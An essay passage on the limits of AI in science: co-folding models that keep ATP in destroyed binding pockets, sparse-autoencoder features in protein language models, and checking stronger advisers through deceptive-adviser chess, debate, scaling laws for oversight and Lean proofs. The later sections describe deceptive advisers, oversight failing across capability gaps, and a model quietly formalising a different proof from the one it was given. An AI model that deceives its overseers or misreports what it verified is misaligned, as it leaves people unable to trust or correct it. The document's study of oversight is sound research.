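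AlphaFold predicts new folds well, so it has probably learned general rules for what a stable backbone looks like. But when a sequence allows more than one structure, it seems to fall back on familiar ones.

### Binding sites that should no longer bind

Masters and colleagues took the mutation test further, and altered binding sites so drastically that a ligand should no longer fit. They began with CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies energy to many processes in the cell. ATP carries negative charges, and several positively charged amino acids hold it in place. The researchers identified the 11 amino acids whose side chains touch it and altered the sequence in three ways:

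- Removal: they replaced all 11 with glycine, which has practically no side chain, so the contacts disappeared.
- Packing: they replaced all 11 with phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water, so that the pocket should be full.
- Inversion: they replaced each with an amino acid of very different size and polarity.

They then used four co-folding models (AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1) to predict the structure of the altered protein with ATP. With the original sequence, AlphaFold 3 had placed ATP within 0.2 Å of its measured position. After the removal, all four models still put ATP in the same place. After the packing, some models shifted ATP, but the predictions stayed close to the original site, and several had overlapping atoms. After the inversion, the models again kept ATP in the pocket.

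CDK2 with ATP had been in the training data, so the researchers repeated the test with a complex that had not, MEK1 bound to an inhibitor. Three of the models hardly moved the inhibitor, and the fourth had never placed it correctly. This rules out the simplest kind of memorisation, recalling one particular complex. But the inhibitor sits in MEK1's ATP pocket, and proteins with such pockets are common in the archive, so the models could still have been relying on familiar examples.

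Masters and colleagues also ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes from a standard collection. After each kind of alteration, more than half of the ligands it had placed correctly stayed where they were. Even when its confidence score was above 80, AlphaFold 3 put 42 to 52 per cent of the ligands in their original binding position after the alteration, compared with 78 per cent before it.

No laboratory made the altered proteins. To find out whether the ligands would really leave, the researchers simulated the forces between the atoms, and estimated how much of the time each ligand would stay bound:

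| | Share of time bound |
|---|---|
| CDK2 with ATP, unaltered | 61% |
| After removal | 42% |
| After packing | 0% |
| After inversion | 0% |

The simulations support the case against the models on packing and inversion, but hardly on removal. ATP would still be in the emptied pocket much of the time, because it also touches the backbone and nothing blocks its way, so a model that keeps it there may be right.

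In another series, the researchers changed the ligand. They attached methyl groups one at a time to a sugar, which made it bulkier and less able to form hydrogen bonds. AlphaFold 3 moved the sugar out gradually, while Chai-1 ejected it after the first methyl group. Masters and colleagues describe Chai-1's response as the expected one, but in their own simulation the sugar stayed bound 81 per cent of the time with one methyl group and 6 per cent with two, so Chai-1 ejected it too early. When the researchers replaced ATP's negative charges with positive ones, which the pocket should repel, two of the models partly moved the ligand and the other two barely changed their predictions.

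Masters and colleagues offer a plausible reason why the models still predict that ATP binds. Changing eleven of about 300 amino acids hardly affects the search for related proteins. The program finds the same alignment and templates as before, and these describe a protein that does bind ATP.

There seems to be no published reply to the study, but one defence of the models is obvious. Someone who gives a co-folding model a protein and a ligand is in effect asking where the ligand goes, and the model's output has no way to indicate that it doesn't bind. The ligand did bind in nearly all the complexes the model trained on, so the old pocket may be the best guess. This could explain the choice of pocket, but not the overlapping atoms, which are impossible wherever the ligand goes, or the high confidence in the result.

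Like the loops that defeat KataGo, the altered pockets were made on purpose and hardly ever occur in the data. But drug designers do ask about unusual pockets and new ligands, and drug resistance often comes from mutations in the pocket where the drug binds.

### What a biologist can check

A biologist who wants to know how an enzyme works may have only a predicted structure. The quickest checks are the pLDDT around the active site and the predicted alignment error between the parts that form it. The biologist can also count the sequences in the alignment, since fewer than about 30 is a warning, and look for a measured structure of a close relative.

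Running the program again with different random starting points shows whether it gives the same answer, but agreement is only weak evidence because the runs share the same parameters and will repeat the same mistakes. For a predicted ligand, Masters and colleagues recommend looking for overlapping atoms and badly matched charges, then simulating the complex. A biologist can also use their experiment as a control, by replacing the amino acids that supposedly hold the ligand and running the prediction again. If the ligand stays in the same place, the model didn't rely on those contacts to place it, and the prediction is poor evidence that they matter.

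None of this can show that a particular side chain points the right way, that the protein has no other structure, or that a mutation leaves the shape unchanged. AlphaFold 2 also does not model ligands, ions or chemical modifications, so the structure it predicts may be one that the enzyme never takes while it works.

Laboratory tests can settle some of these questions without a full measurement of the structure. If the predicted structure suggests that an amino acid is essential to the reaction, the biologist can replace it and see whether the enzyme stops working. This tests the biologist's inference from the prediction, which is often what matters. But the enzyme could stop working for another reason, for instance because the replacement keeps it from folding.

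When the details do matter, a prediction can make the structure easier to measure. X-ray data lack part of the information needed to compute an electron density map, and crystallographers can fill the gap with a sufficiently similar structure. *AlphaFold two years on* reports that predictions have worked for this even where every measured structure of a related protein had failed. The resulting map can then show where the prediction was wrong, as it did for the coral protein.

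A prediction can also be useful without being right in every detail. According to *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes*, AlphaFold 2's structures had looked worse than measured ones at reproducing known ligand positions. But when researchers used both kinds of structure to search for new ligands and tested the candidates in the laboratory, they found similar numbers of ligands, of similar quality. A chemist who tests every candidate anyway can tolerate a few wrong side chains, because the tests will rule out molecules that don't bind.

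## Reading the features inside protein language models

AlphaFold 2 looks up related proteins for every prediction. A protein language model receives only one sequence, so whatever it has learned about related proteins must be in its parameters. Researchers now search these models' activations for biological patterns, and some hope to find ones that no biologist has described. So far they have mostly found patterns that databases already listed, partly because of how they score their findings.

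### Learning from hidden amino acids

A protein language model is a network trained to predict hidden amino acids in protein sequences. For each hidden position, the network gives a probability to each of the twenty amino acids. The penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct one. Giving all twenty equal probability means p = 0.05 and a penalty of 3.0, while p = 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.7.

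The training data contain no structures or descriptions of what the proteins do, but some knowledge of both helps in predicting hidden amino acids. Many proteins hold a zinc ion with four amino acids, often cysteines, at typical distances along the chain. If one of the four is hidden, a network that recognises the other three can predict it with confidence. Mutations that break such a site tend to die out, so the pattern recurs in many sequences, and learning it improves the network's predictions whether or not anyone has named it.

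Biologists have named relatively few motifs, which are short stretches of sequence that recur because they do a particular job. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* (Hou, Liu and Shen, 2025) reports that the Eukaryotic Linear Motif database lists only about 350, because finding one takes slow laboratory work. A model trained on millions of sequences may well have picked up others.

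### Splitting activations into features

The smallest version of ESM-2, a widely used protein language model, has six layers and 320 activations per layer for each amino acid. Researchers often call each activation a neuron. There are far more than 320 things worth noting about an amino acid, so the network has to use the same neurons to represent several of them. This is called superposition, and it makes single neurons hard to interpret.

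A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a few active features out of a large set, in the hope that each has one meaning. If x is the list of activations for one amino acid, the encoder computes the features

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations from the features:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ.

Each feature i has its own direction dᵢ, and fᵢ is how strongly it is active. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to reduce

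‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|.

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero. In a common variant called TopK, the autoencoder keeps the k largest features and sets the others to zero, so it doesn't need the second term.

Suppose there are two activations and three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that b and c are zero, W uses the same three directions, and k is 1. For x = (1.2, 1.6), the encoder computes 1.2, 1.6 and 1.2 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 2.0. It keeps only the third feature, and the decoder reconstructs x exactly, as 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). For x = (2, 0), the encoder computes 2, 0 and 1.2, and keeps only the first feature. The first activation is positive in both cases, so someone who read it alone would confuse two patterns that the encoder represents with different features.

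Unlike a linear probe, an autoencoder doesn't need anyone to define a concept first, which is the main argument for using it to look for unknown patterns. But someone still has to work out afterwards what each feature means, if anything.

### InterPLM and the Swiss-Prot labels

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of the small ESM-2 model, using five million protein sequences. They expanded each layer's 320 neurons to 10,240 features, according to the methods section. The results section gives 10,420, which is probably an error, since 10,240 is 32 × 320.

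To find out what the features represent, they used Swiss-Prot, a protein database that curators review by hand. Its entries mark which stretches of a protein form a binding site, a domain and so on. Simon and Zou compared each feature with 433 such concepts and scored every match by

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of feature-activating amino acids that carry the annotation. Simon and Zou measured recall as the share of annotated domains in which the feature is active on at least one amino acid, rather than the usual share of annotated amino acids that activate it.

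One feature is active on only two positions in each tyrosine recombinase, an enzyme whose annotated domain is hundreds of amino acids long. Its recall is 0.011 and its F1 about 0.02 under the normal definition, but both are 1 under the domain definition. This more generous definition is reasonable for a feature that marks a precise spot in a long domain, but a high score doesn't mean that the feature marks the domain's full extent.

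A feature counted as matched if it scored above 0.5 with some concept, both on the proteins used to choose the match and on a separate set:

| | Single neurons | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Number per layer | 320 | 10,240 |
| Matched to a concept, at most | 46 | 2,548 |
| Share matched (arithmetic) | 14% | 25% |
| Different concepts matched | 15 | 143 |

Most of the jump from 46 to 2,548 comes from having 32 times as many features to match, since the share that matched less than doubled. The rise from 15 concepts to 143 is more impressive. A larger set also has more chances to match a concept by luck, but Simon and Zou controlled for this by training autoencoders on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled parameters. Those autoencoders produced hundreds of features for particular amino acids but none that matched a Swiss-Prot concept, so the features from the original model reflect something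 ESM-2 learned.

Simon and Zou also changed features to see whether the model uses them. In collagen, a protein in tendons and skin, every third amino acid is a glycine. They chose three features that are active on such repeats and gave ESM-2 a short sequence with a glycine in the second position and a blank in the fifth. When they raised the three features on the glycine alone, the model gave glycine a higher probability in the blank. Raising features that respond to any glycine had no such effect at a distance. In a longer sequence, the effect extended to later repeats and faded out around the fifth blank.

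This is the same kind of causal evidence that researchers obtained for Leela Chess Zero, but it concerns a pattern biologists have known for decades. Simon and Zou say they tested only a few simple sequences.

### A missing annotation

Nudix enzymes share a short motif, the Nudix box, which binds metal ions. InterPLM feature 939 is active on a single conserved amino acid in this motif. Every protein that strongly activated the feature had a Nudix box marked in Swiss-Prot except one (accession number B2GFH1), which was a false positive by the usual scoring.

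Simon and Zou noticed that the sequence around the active position looked much like the marked motifs in the other proteins. They then looked the protein up in InterPro, another database, and found a reference to a Nudix motif. They took this as confirmation that Swiss-Prot was missing a label.

The InterPro entry confirms that the protein contains a Nudix motif somewhere, but not that the motif is at the position the feature marks. Nobody did an experiment, and InterPro assigns proteins to families largely by comparing their sequences with those of known members, so its agreement comes from applying an older method to the same sequence. The feature was probably right, but InterPro already listed the protein as containing the motif.

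Reviewers on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, asked why the protein had no label. They wanted to know whether the usual approach, which is to search for similar sequences with a program called BLAST and compare their annotations, would have failed here. They also asked about TrEMBL, the automatically annotated counterpart of Swiss-Prot. The feature would be much more useful if neither BLAST nor TrEMBL had suggested the label.

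Another feature is active in enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules, and most of these enzymes have no annotated binding sites. In one annotated enzyme, the binding sites lie next to the positions where the feature is active, so Simon and Zou proposed corresponding sites in an unannotated one. They say these proposals still need validation.

### Larger models, and structure predictors

In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) also trained autoencoders on ESM-2, with the aim of "studying the model to study the biology". They found that the model represents a protein with a mixture of general features and features specific to one protein family. They used linear probes on the features to predict a protein's heat stability or its location in the cell, and recovered known sequence signals that affect these properties. Some features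 that helped with these predictions had no known function, and Adams and colleagues offer them as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms.

In May 2026 the research organisation Biohub released ESMC, a protein language model trained on about 2.8 billion sequences. The autoencoder that Biohub describes most fully turns 2,560 activations in layer 60 into 16,384 features, of which 64 are active at each position. The developers chose the number of features before training, although Biohub's announcement for a talk, *ESMC Interpretability and the ESM Atlas*, says the researchers found 16,384 features that organise protein biology. The developers offer versions with 8,192 to 131,072 features. Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview* explains that a small set may have one feature for all metal-binding sites, while a larger one has separate features for zinc fingers, iron–sulphur clusters and calcium-binding loops.

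Language-model agents based on GPT-5 wrote a description of each feature. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used the features to predict which of 161 classes an enzyme belongs to. A simple classifier given only a list of each protein's 64 most active features classified 78.9 per cent of 974 test proteins correctly. Adding how strongly the features were active raised this to 85.6 per cent. BLAST, which copies the class of the most similar known sequence, classified 80.5 per cent correctly.

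BLAST found no similar sequence for 123 of the proteins, and Hu and colleagues counted these as errors by BLAST. It was right for about 92 per cent of the other 851. For the 123 without a match, the top five predictions from the features included the correct class 62 per cent of the time. So a biologist should still start with BLAST, and turn to the features when it finds nothing. Hu and colleagues didn't test a classifier on ESMC's raw activations, so the features' accuracy may come from the language model rather than the autoencoder.

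In their abstract, they also report 169,859 uncharacterised proteins that look like enzymes. They found these by searching existing domain annotations for words such as "hydrolase", without using the features.

#### Features for pairs of positions

Structure predictors such as Boltz-2 are harder to take apart because, like AlphaFold 2, they keep a table of all pairs of positions. An ordinary autoencoder would need features for each pair, and a protein of 400 amino acids has 160,000 entries. Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *PairSAE*, instead summarise each position's row and column in the table and add the summary to the position's own activations. From these they compute a single list of features hᵢ for position i, which then has to rebuild both the position's activations and the pair table. Leaving out constants, the two reconstructions are

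ŝᵢ = D hᵢ and ẑᵢⱼ = R hᵢ + C hⱼ.

With the second formula, the features can record that a position tends to be in contact with others, but the sum can't express which pairs touch. Suppose positions 1 and 2 touch, and so do 3 and 4, but 1 doesn't touch 4 and 3 doesn't touch 2. If each contact is entered as 1 and each non-contact as 0, the entries for the two touching pairs add up to 2 and those for the other two pairs add up to 0. But the formula builds both totals from the same four terms, so they have to be equal.

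PairSAE had a feature with an F1 of at least 0.5 for 29.1 per cent of the concepts tested when counting position by position, and for 53.2 per cent with a recall rule like Simon and Zou's. The corresponding figures for the neurons of a larger ESM-2 model were 0.8 and 19.7 per cent. The model and the method both differ, so this comparison doesn't show how much the autoencoder contributed.

Migliorini and colleagues then used 291 features to predict Boltz-2's estimates of how strongly ligands bind, rather than laboratory measurements. The features accounted for about half of the variation in those estimates. Most of the ten most influential features were active on the ligand, and these remained unnamed because ligands have hardly any annotations.

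*RumiFold*, a 2026 paper on a language model that folds proteins, examines a similar set of 16,384 features. When the researchers replaced the model's stored values with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the quality of its answers hardly changed, so the features capture most of the information the model uses. The paper also reports that most of the labeled features detect a protein family or domain and are active on only a few amino acids of each member. Researchers at MIT found much the same in other models, where the features most often represented protein families and certain functions, according to MIT CSAIL's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*.

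### What the models store

In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) investigated how ESM-2 predicts which amino acids touch in the folded protein. They changed each amino acid in a sequence to every other kind and recorded how the model's predictions shifted at all the other positions. The pairs of positions that most influenced each other were largely those that evolve together, which older statistical methods extract from alignments of related proteins.

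Zhang and colleagues then hid most of a sequence to test how much of it the model needs. The model recovered contacts best when it was given a short window around each of the two touching segments. A model that computed the fold from physical principles should need much more of the chain. They conclude that the model has stored pairs of motifs that are often in contact, and that it predicts a contact when both appear in a sequence.

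This limits what anyone can expect to discover from the features. A feature may well point to a motif that recurs in thousands of proteins and that no curator has described. That would be a real discovery, though in principle someone could have made it by aligning the sequences and counting. The feature is much less likely to show why the motif matters. A mechanism that evolved only once, in a protein with few relatives, leaves almost no statistics for the model to store.

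A feature labelled "metal-binding site" might detect metal binding or just family resemblance. The reviewers on PREreview suggest a good test, which is to look at related proteins that have lost the function. If the feature stays active on them, it detects the family. The co-folding models failed a similar test when they left ATP in a ruined binding pocket.

### Scoring new features against old labels

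Suppose a feature marks a real binding site in 100 proteins, and curators have annotated the site in 20 of them. Precision is 0.2 and recall is at most 1, so F1 is at most 0.33, below the threshold of 0.5. If nobody has annotated the site, F1 is 0, the same as for a feature that responds to no consistent pattern. A feature can pass only if at least a third of the positions it marks already carry the label. The Nudix feature could reveal a gap in the annotations only because they were otherwise nearly complete.

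The scoring also influenced which features were available to score. Simon and Zou trained 20 autoencoders for each layer, with different settings, and kept the one whose features best matched Swiss-Prot. They would have rejected an autoencoder that found more unknown patterns but fewer known ones. Schut and colleagues did the opposite in chess, discarding concepts that human games could account for.

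Hou and colleagues also object that comparison with known sites "cannot reveal novel motifs". They add that using a language model to write the labels doesn't solve the problem, because this still relies on what is known about the proteins.

#### Labels written by another model

Simon and Zou checked their automatic labels. For each feature, they gave the language model Claude database entries for about 40 proteins, along with how strongly each protein activated the feature, and asked for a description. Claude then used the description to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the feature. Across 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.72. This is a fair test of whether a description is useful, but a weak test of whether it is correct. Claude had to predict only the highest activation in each protein, and a family name may be enough for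 that, so a description could identify the right family but be wrong about what the feature marks within it.

The descriptions of the ESMC features call for more caution. Hu and colleagues list eleven categories, such as ligand binding and structural motifs, that cover 16,113 of the 16,384 features. In InterPLM, fewer than 20 per cent of features could be labelled using Swiss-Prot. GPT-5 may have recognised more, but a labeller that assigns a biological meaning to 98 per cent of features isn't much help in identifying meaningless ones. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions may contain errors and recommend that experts check the important ones.

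A convincing label can also make a feature seem more important than it is. Hydrolases are enzymes that split molecules with the help of water, and many of them use a "catalytic triad". The most informative feature for hydrolases has a description that fits this textbook chemistry, but its mutual information with the enzyme class is only 0.025. Knowing whether the feature is active removes less than 5 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an enzyme is a hydrolase. The classifier uses many features together, so citing this one as the reason for a prediction would be misleading.

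Independent tests of labelled features are rare, but *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding viral DNA in bacterial genomes, tested one that Evo 2's developers had reported. Evo 2 is a language model for DNA, and the feature was said to mark viral DNA. It worked cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, it averaged 0.636, compared with 0.680 for an ordinary classifier trained on the same model. The label was roughly right, but the feature was less reliable than the label suggested.

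### Ways around the old labels

Features can also be compared with laboratory measurements. Hou and colleagues trained their autoencoder, MotifAE, on a larger ESM-2 model, with an extra term that encourages a feature to stay active over neighbouring amino acids. They then used laboratory data on how mutations change the stability of 412 small protein domains. They gave each of the 40,960 features a switch that could turn it off, and trained the switches to make the model's predictions match the data as closely as possible.

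This left 1,404 features. On domains unlike those used for training, the median correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.61, compared with 0.43 for ESM-2 alone. ESM-2 was not trained on stability data, so any method that was could be expected to do somewhat better. But the selected features also tended to be active on amino acids buried inside the protein, which matter most for stability, even though the method was not given their locations. A feature can pass this test without matching any database label, although the test finds only features related to a property that someone chose to measure.

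Features can also be compared with a protein's shape. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) examines whether features correspond to local geometry in the protein, which a program can compute from a structure without a curator's judgement.

Simple baselines remain a problem for this research. Biologists have long estimated the importance of an amino acid by its conservation, or how little it varies between related proteins. Hou and colleagues found that conservation predicts the effects of mutations at least as well as their best single feature. They reply that conservation doesn't show whether an amino acid matters for stability, binding or something else, while a set of features selected for one property can. That is a good reason to prefer features if the selection really separates the properties, which they have shown only for stability.

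Critics also point out that an autoencoder starts from random parameters, so a second run on the same activations may divide them up differently. An unnamed feature that appears in only one run may reflect the autoencoder more than it reflects proteins. *Structure tokens sharpen the feature vocabulary of protein language models* offers some reassurance, reporting that 78 per cent of features converge between ESM-2 and its successor ESM-3, compared with 14 per cent by chance. Unlabelled features that recur in this way are a good place to start looking for new biology. But two models trained on similar databases can share biases, so recurrence doesn't show that a feature has a biological function.

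None of these studies tested a feature in the laboratory. Hou and colleagues used their features to design more stable proteins, but checked the designs only with other programs. Biohub (2026) did run laboratory experiments, in which between 36 and 88 per cent of its small designed proteins bound to their targets, depending on the target. Those experiments tested designs made with a structure predictor built on ESMC, and did not test whether any feature's label is correct. Onkar Gujral, one of the MIT researchers, expects new biology to come later, "when the models get a lot more powerful".

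Researchers could test an unlabelled feature directly without a more powerful model. They could pick one that recurs across models, replace the amino acids where it is active in several unrelated proteins, and measure which functions the proteins lose. For comparison, they would replace equally conserved amino acids where the feature is inactive. If both kinds of change did the same damage, the feature would add no information beyond conservation. If only the first kind disabled the same function in every protein, the researchers would have found something that they could not have learned from any database.

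## Checking an adviser stronger than oneself

A biologist who doubts what a feature means can test it in the laboratory, but some people must act on an answer they can't derive themselves before anyone can find out whether it is right. They depend on advisers who know more than they do and may be mistaken or dishonest. Researchers have looked for ways to help the weaker party in this situation, and mathematicians have recently had to deal with it in earnest.

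### One honest adviser and two liars

Chess is convenient for such experiments because ratings measure how much stronger an adviser is, and an engine can show afterwards which advice was good. *Deception Chess* describes a game that members of the forum LessWrong organised for this purpose. A weak player, A, plays a stronger opponent, B, with advice from several strong players, the Cs. Some of the Cs are trying to make A lose, and A doesn't know which.

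In the first game, A was a volunteer named Alex and B was Komodo 12, a computer opponent on Chess.com. B has to be stronger than A because A might otherwise win without help. One adviser was honest and two were deceptive. Someone else assigned these roles at random and told the advisers in private. A second game had a different player and a different version of Komodo.

A deceptive adviser can recommend good moves for most of the game and save its one bad suggestion for a position where the mistake is hard to see. Suppose A faces ten decisions where following a liar would lose the game, and picks the honest adviser's move 80 per cent of the time. The chance of getting all ten right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent.

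A more basic difficulty, according to players who discussed the games, is that advisers on both sides can defend their moves with general rules A has heard before, but the right move depends on details of the position that A can't judge. Others objected that the computer opponents made A's task too easy because they don't set traps, so the liars had to talk A into an active mistake.

One or two games show very little. Even if the same side won twice, the 95 per cent interval for its true winning rate would run from about 16 to 100 per cent. Factors unrelated to deception also affect the outcome. In one game, an adviser had to spend part of the opening explaining chess notation. To measure the effect of the lies, the same player would have to play many games against the same opponent, including some with only honest advisers and some with no advisers.

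The organisers could learn more from each game by counting how often A follows the honest adviser, instead of only recording the result. The advisers may disagree dozens of times in one game. A's decisions aren't independent, since A's trust in an adviser carries over from move to move, but counting them would at least show whether A chooses the honest adviser more often than chance.

### Debate before a weaker judge

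In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested a more structured use of disagreement, in which two equally strong programs defend opposite answers and a weaker judge decides which answer is right.

Suppose two chess programs disagree about whether a knight sacrifice wins. With about 30 legal moves on each turn, the next six turns can go in more than 700 million ways, far too many for a judge to examine. In a debate, one program names the move it would play after the sacrifice, the other names a reply meant to refute it, and they continue until they reach a position simple enough for the judge to see who is winning. If the sacrifice is unsound, some line of play refutes it, and a strong opponent can lead the judge to the step where the claim fails, which is the only step the judge needs to check.

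Debate works only if the opponent can find the faulty step. Before 2022, a debate between two copies of KataGo about whether a loop was safe would have failed, because both would have misjudged it.

Some evidence suggests that debate helps. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges were not allowed to read. Human judges picked the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when they had neither the story nor a debate. For weaker language models acting as judges, accuracy rose from 48 to 76 per cent. But these judges lacked only the text and could understand a passage once a debater quoted it, whereas a beginner who is shown a grandmaster's position still can't understand it.

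#### Arguments too long to check

A more serious objection is that an argument can be too long for anyone, even the honest debater, to find its flaw. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020.

Suppose a debater claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime. The debater divides the possible divisors into a million ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no divisor. The opponent knows the number isn't prime, because quick tests can show this without finding a divisor. At least one of the claims must therefore be false, but the opponent can't say which, since finding the divisors of such a number may be hopeless even for a very strong program. If only one claim is false, a judge who could somehow check 100 of them would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it.

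In this case the opponent could show the judge the quick test. For other questions there may be no shortcut, and then the judge can't tell a sound argument in a million parts from an unsound one. Rejecting all long arguments wouldn't solve the problem, because some true claims may have no short argument.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras propose different rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). The opponent only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true, rather than find the flaw. They prove that an honest debater can win under these rules without far more computing power than a dishonest one. The proof assumes that the conclusion doesn't depend on very small differences in the estimates, and it isn't clear how many real arguments meet this condition.

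### How the gap in strength matters

Under the Elo formula, a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9 per cent. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues studied what happens when the weaker side must supervise the stronger one. They treat oversight as a game between the two and give each side an Elo score for that game. The score rises with general ability, except among the weakest systems, which can't play the game at all, and the strongest, for which more ability no longer helps.

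Researchers also study chains of overseers, in which a trusted system supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Suppose the rules of the game favour the overseer by 400 points, so that it wins 91 per cent of the time against an equally able system and 50 per cent of the time against one 400 points stronger. If an intermediate system splits that gap into two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76 per cent of the time, and both succeed 58 per cent of the time. With three steps the figure drops to 56 per cent, because each step is easier but there are more that can fail. If the rules favoured neither side, adding an intermediate system would lower the chance of success from 9 per cent to 6 per cent.

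Engels and colleagues first tested their framework on a version of the simple game Nim. They then measured how performance depends on general ability in four more realistic games, and calculated how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points in general ability:

| Game | Success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about unmasking liars | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code, about weaknesses hidden in programs | 10.0% |
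| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fall further as the gap widens. The overseer succeeds much more often in Debate than in the other games, but still fails almost half the time. The figures come from applying the theory to the measured curves, so they depend on how well success in these games represents success in supervising a real system. They also depend on the rules of each game, and better rules could help the overseer as much as greater ability would.

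### A check that needs no understanding

Mathematicians can avoid much of this by having a program check the proof. Lean is a programming language in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step against a fixed set of logical rules. The check doesn't depend on why anyone took a step or whether the author is trustworthy. The length of the argument matters little, since a computer can check the millionth step as thoroughly as the first. Like the exhaustive chess tables, a checked proof covers every case.

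If Lean accepts a proof, the stated theorem follows from the definitions and axioms. Readers still have to check that the author hasn't added convenient axioms or used Lean's "sorry" command, which marks a gap to fill in later. Lean can report both.

But Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose a typing error makes a theorem begin "for every number greater than 10 and less than 2". No such number exists, so the theorem is true whatever its conclusion, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Errors in real formalisations are usually harder to spot, because they can be in definitions many files away from the theorem.

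#### A correct proof of a different argument

A second gap lies between the Lean code and the paper that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate it with the claim that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. The claim is true, because p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to write this argument in Lean. (At x = 0 the false factorisation gives −1, while p(0) is 1.) The model returned a Lean proof that used the right factors. Lean accepted it, as it should have, but someone who took this as a check of the original argument would have believed a false proof.

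The same thing can happen in long papers. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize. It published a paper and a Lean proof. In one lemma, the paper bounds certain derivatives of a solution using four additional derivatives of the input. Bastounis and colleagues found that the corresponding Lean theorem needs five, so it is a weaker result. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound from the paper's, by a different argument. They say the Lean proof therefore doesn't show that the paper is right, though they don't claim that the paper is wrong.

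Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen believes the Lean code solves the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem is still proved, but mathematicians who study the paper to learn why it holds are reading an argument that nobody has verified.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the task is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This worst-case result rules out a perfect automatic translator, but it doesn't prevent a mathematician from comparing one theorem with its formal version.

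### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, written by an unreleased model. The next day it withdrew three of them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error in one invalidated its argument and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 more. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists repaired proofs, corrected claims and clearer hypotheses among the changes.

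Leech, Fraser and Grietzer note in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that such repairs are normal in advanced mathematics. By their count, OpenAI claimed complete solutions to 63 per cent of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it claimed results on roughly one in eleven. This selection makes the unformalised proofs harder to judge, because a model that sometimes produces convincing but false proofs has about 4,000 chances to do so. OpenAI has not published the failed attempts, though Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked it to.

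Complete Lean proofs accompany 42 per cent of the results, or about 156 of the 372. Leech and colleagues write that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the release, marks the main result as formalised in 19 of the 38 families of papers it lists, but closer inspection found that in at least two of these the Lean code covered only part of what the papers claimed.

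#### What mathematicians have confirmed

Progress has been slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, an expert on Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. Infobae reports that he found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified. He expects mathematicians to take time to accept the results.

By the end of November, the share of formalised results was still about 42 per cent, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results without a Lean proof. This is an informed guess rather than a count, and a few weeks is a short time to referee hundreds of papers.

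One of the unconfirmed results is a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another of the prize problems. The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that this result had simplified his work by removing several technical obstacles. But nobody had yet verified the proof, and he didn't know whether anyone understood it, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of the article. If the proof fails, whatever he has built on it may fail too, as happened with the two papers that depended on the sign error.

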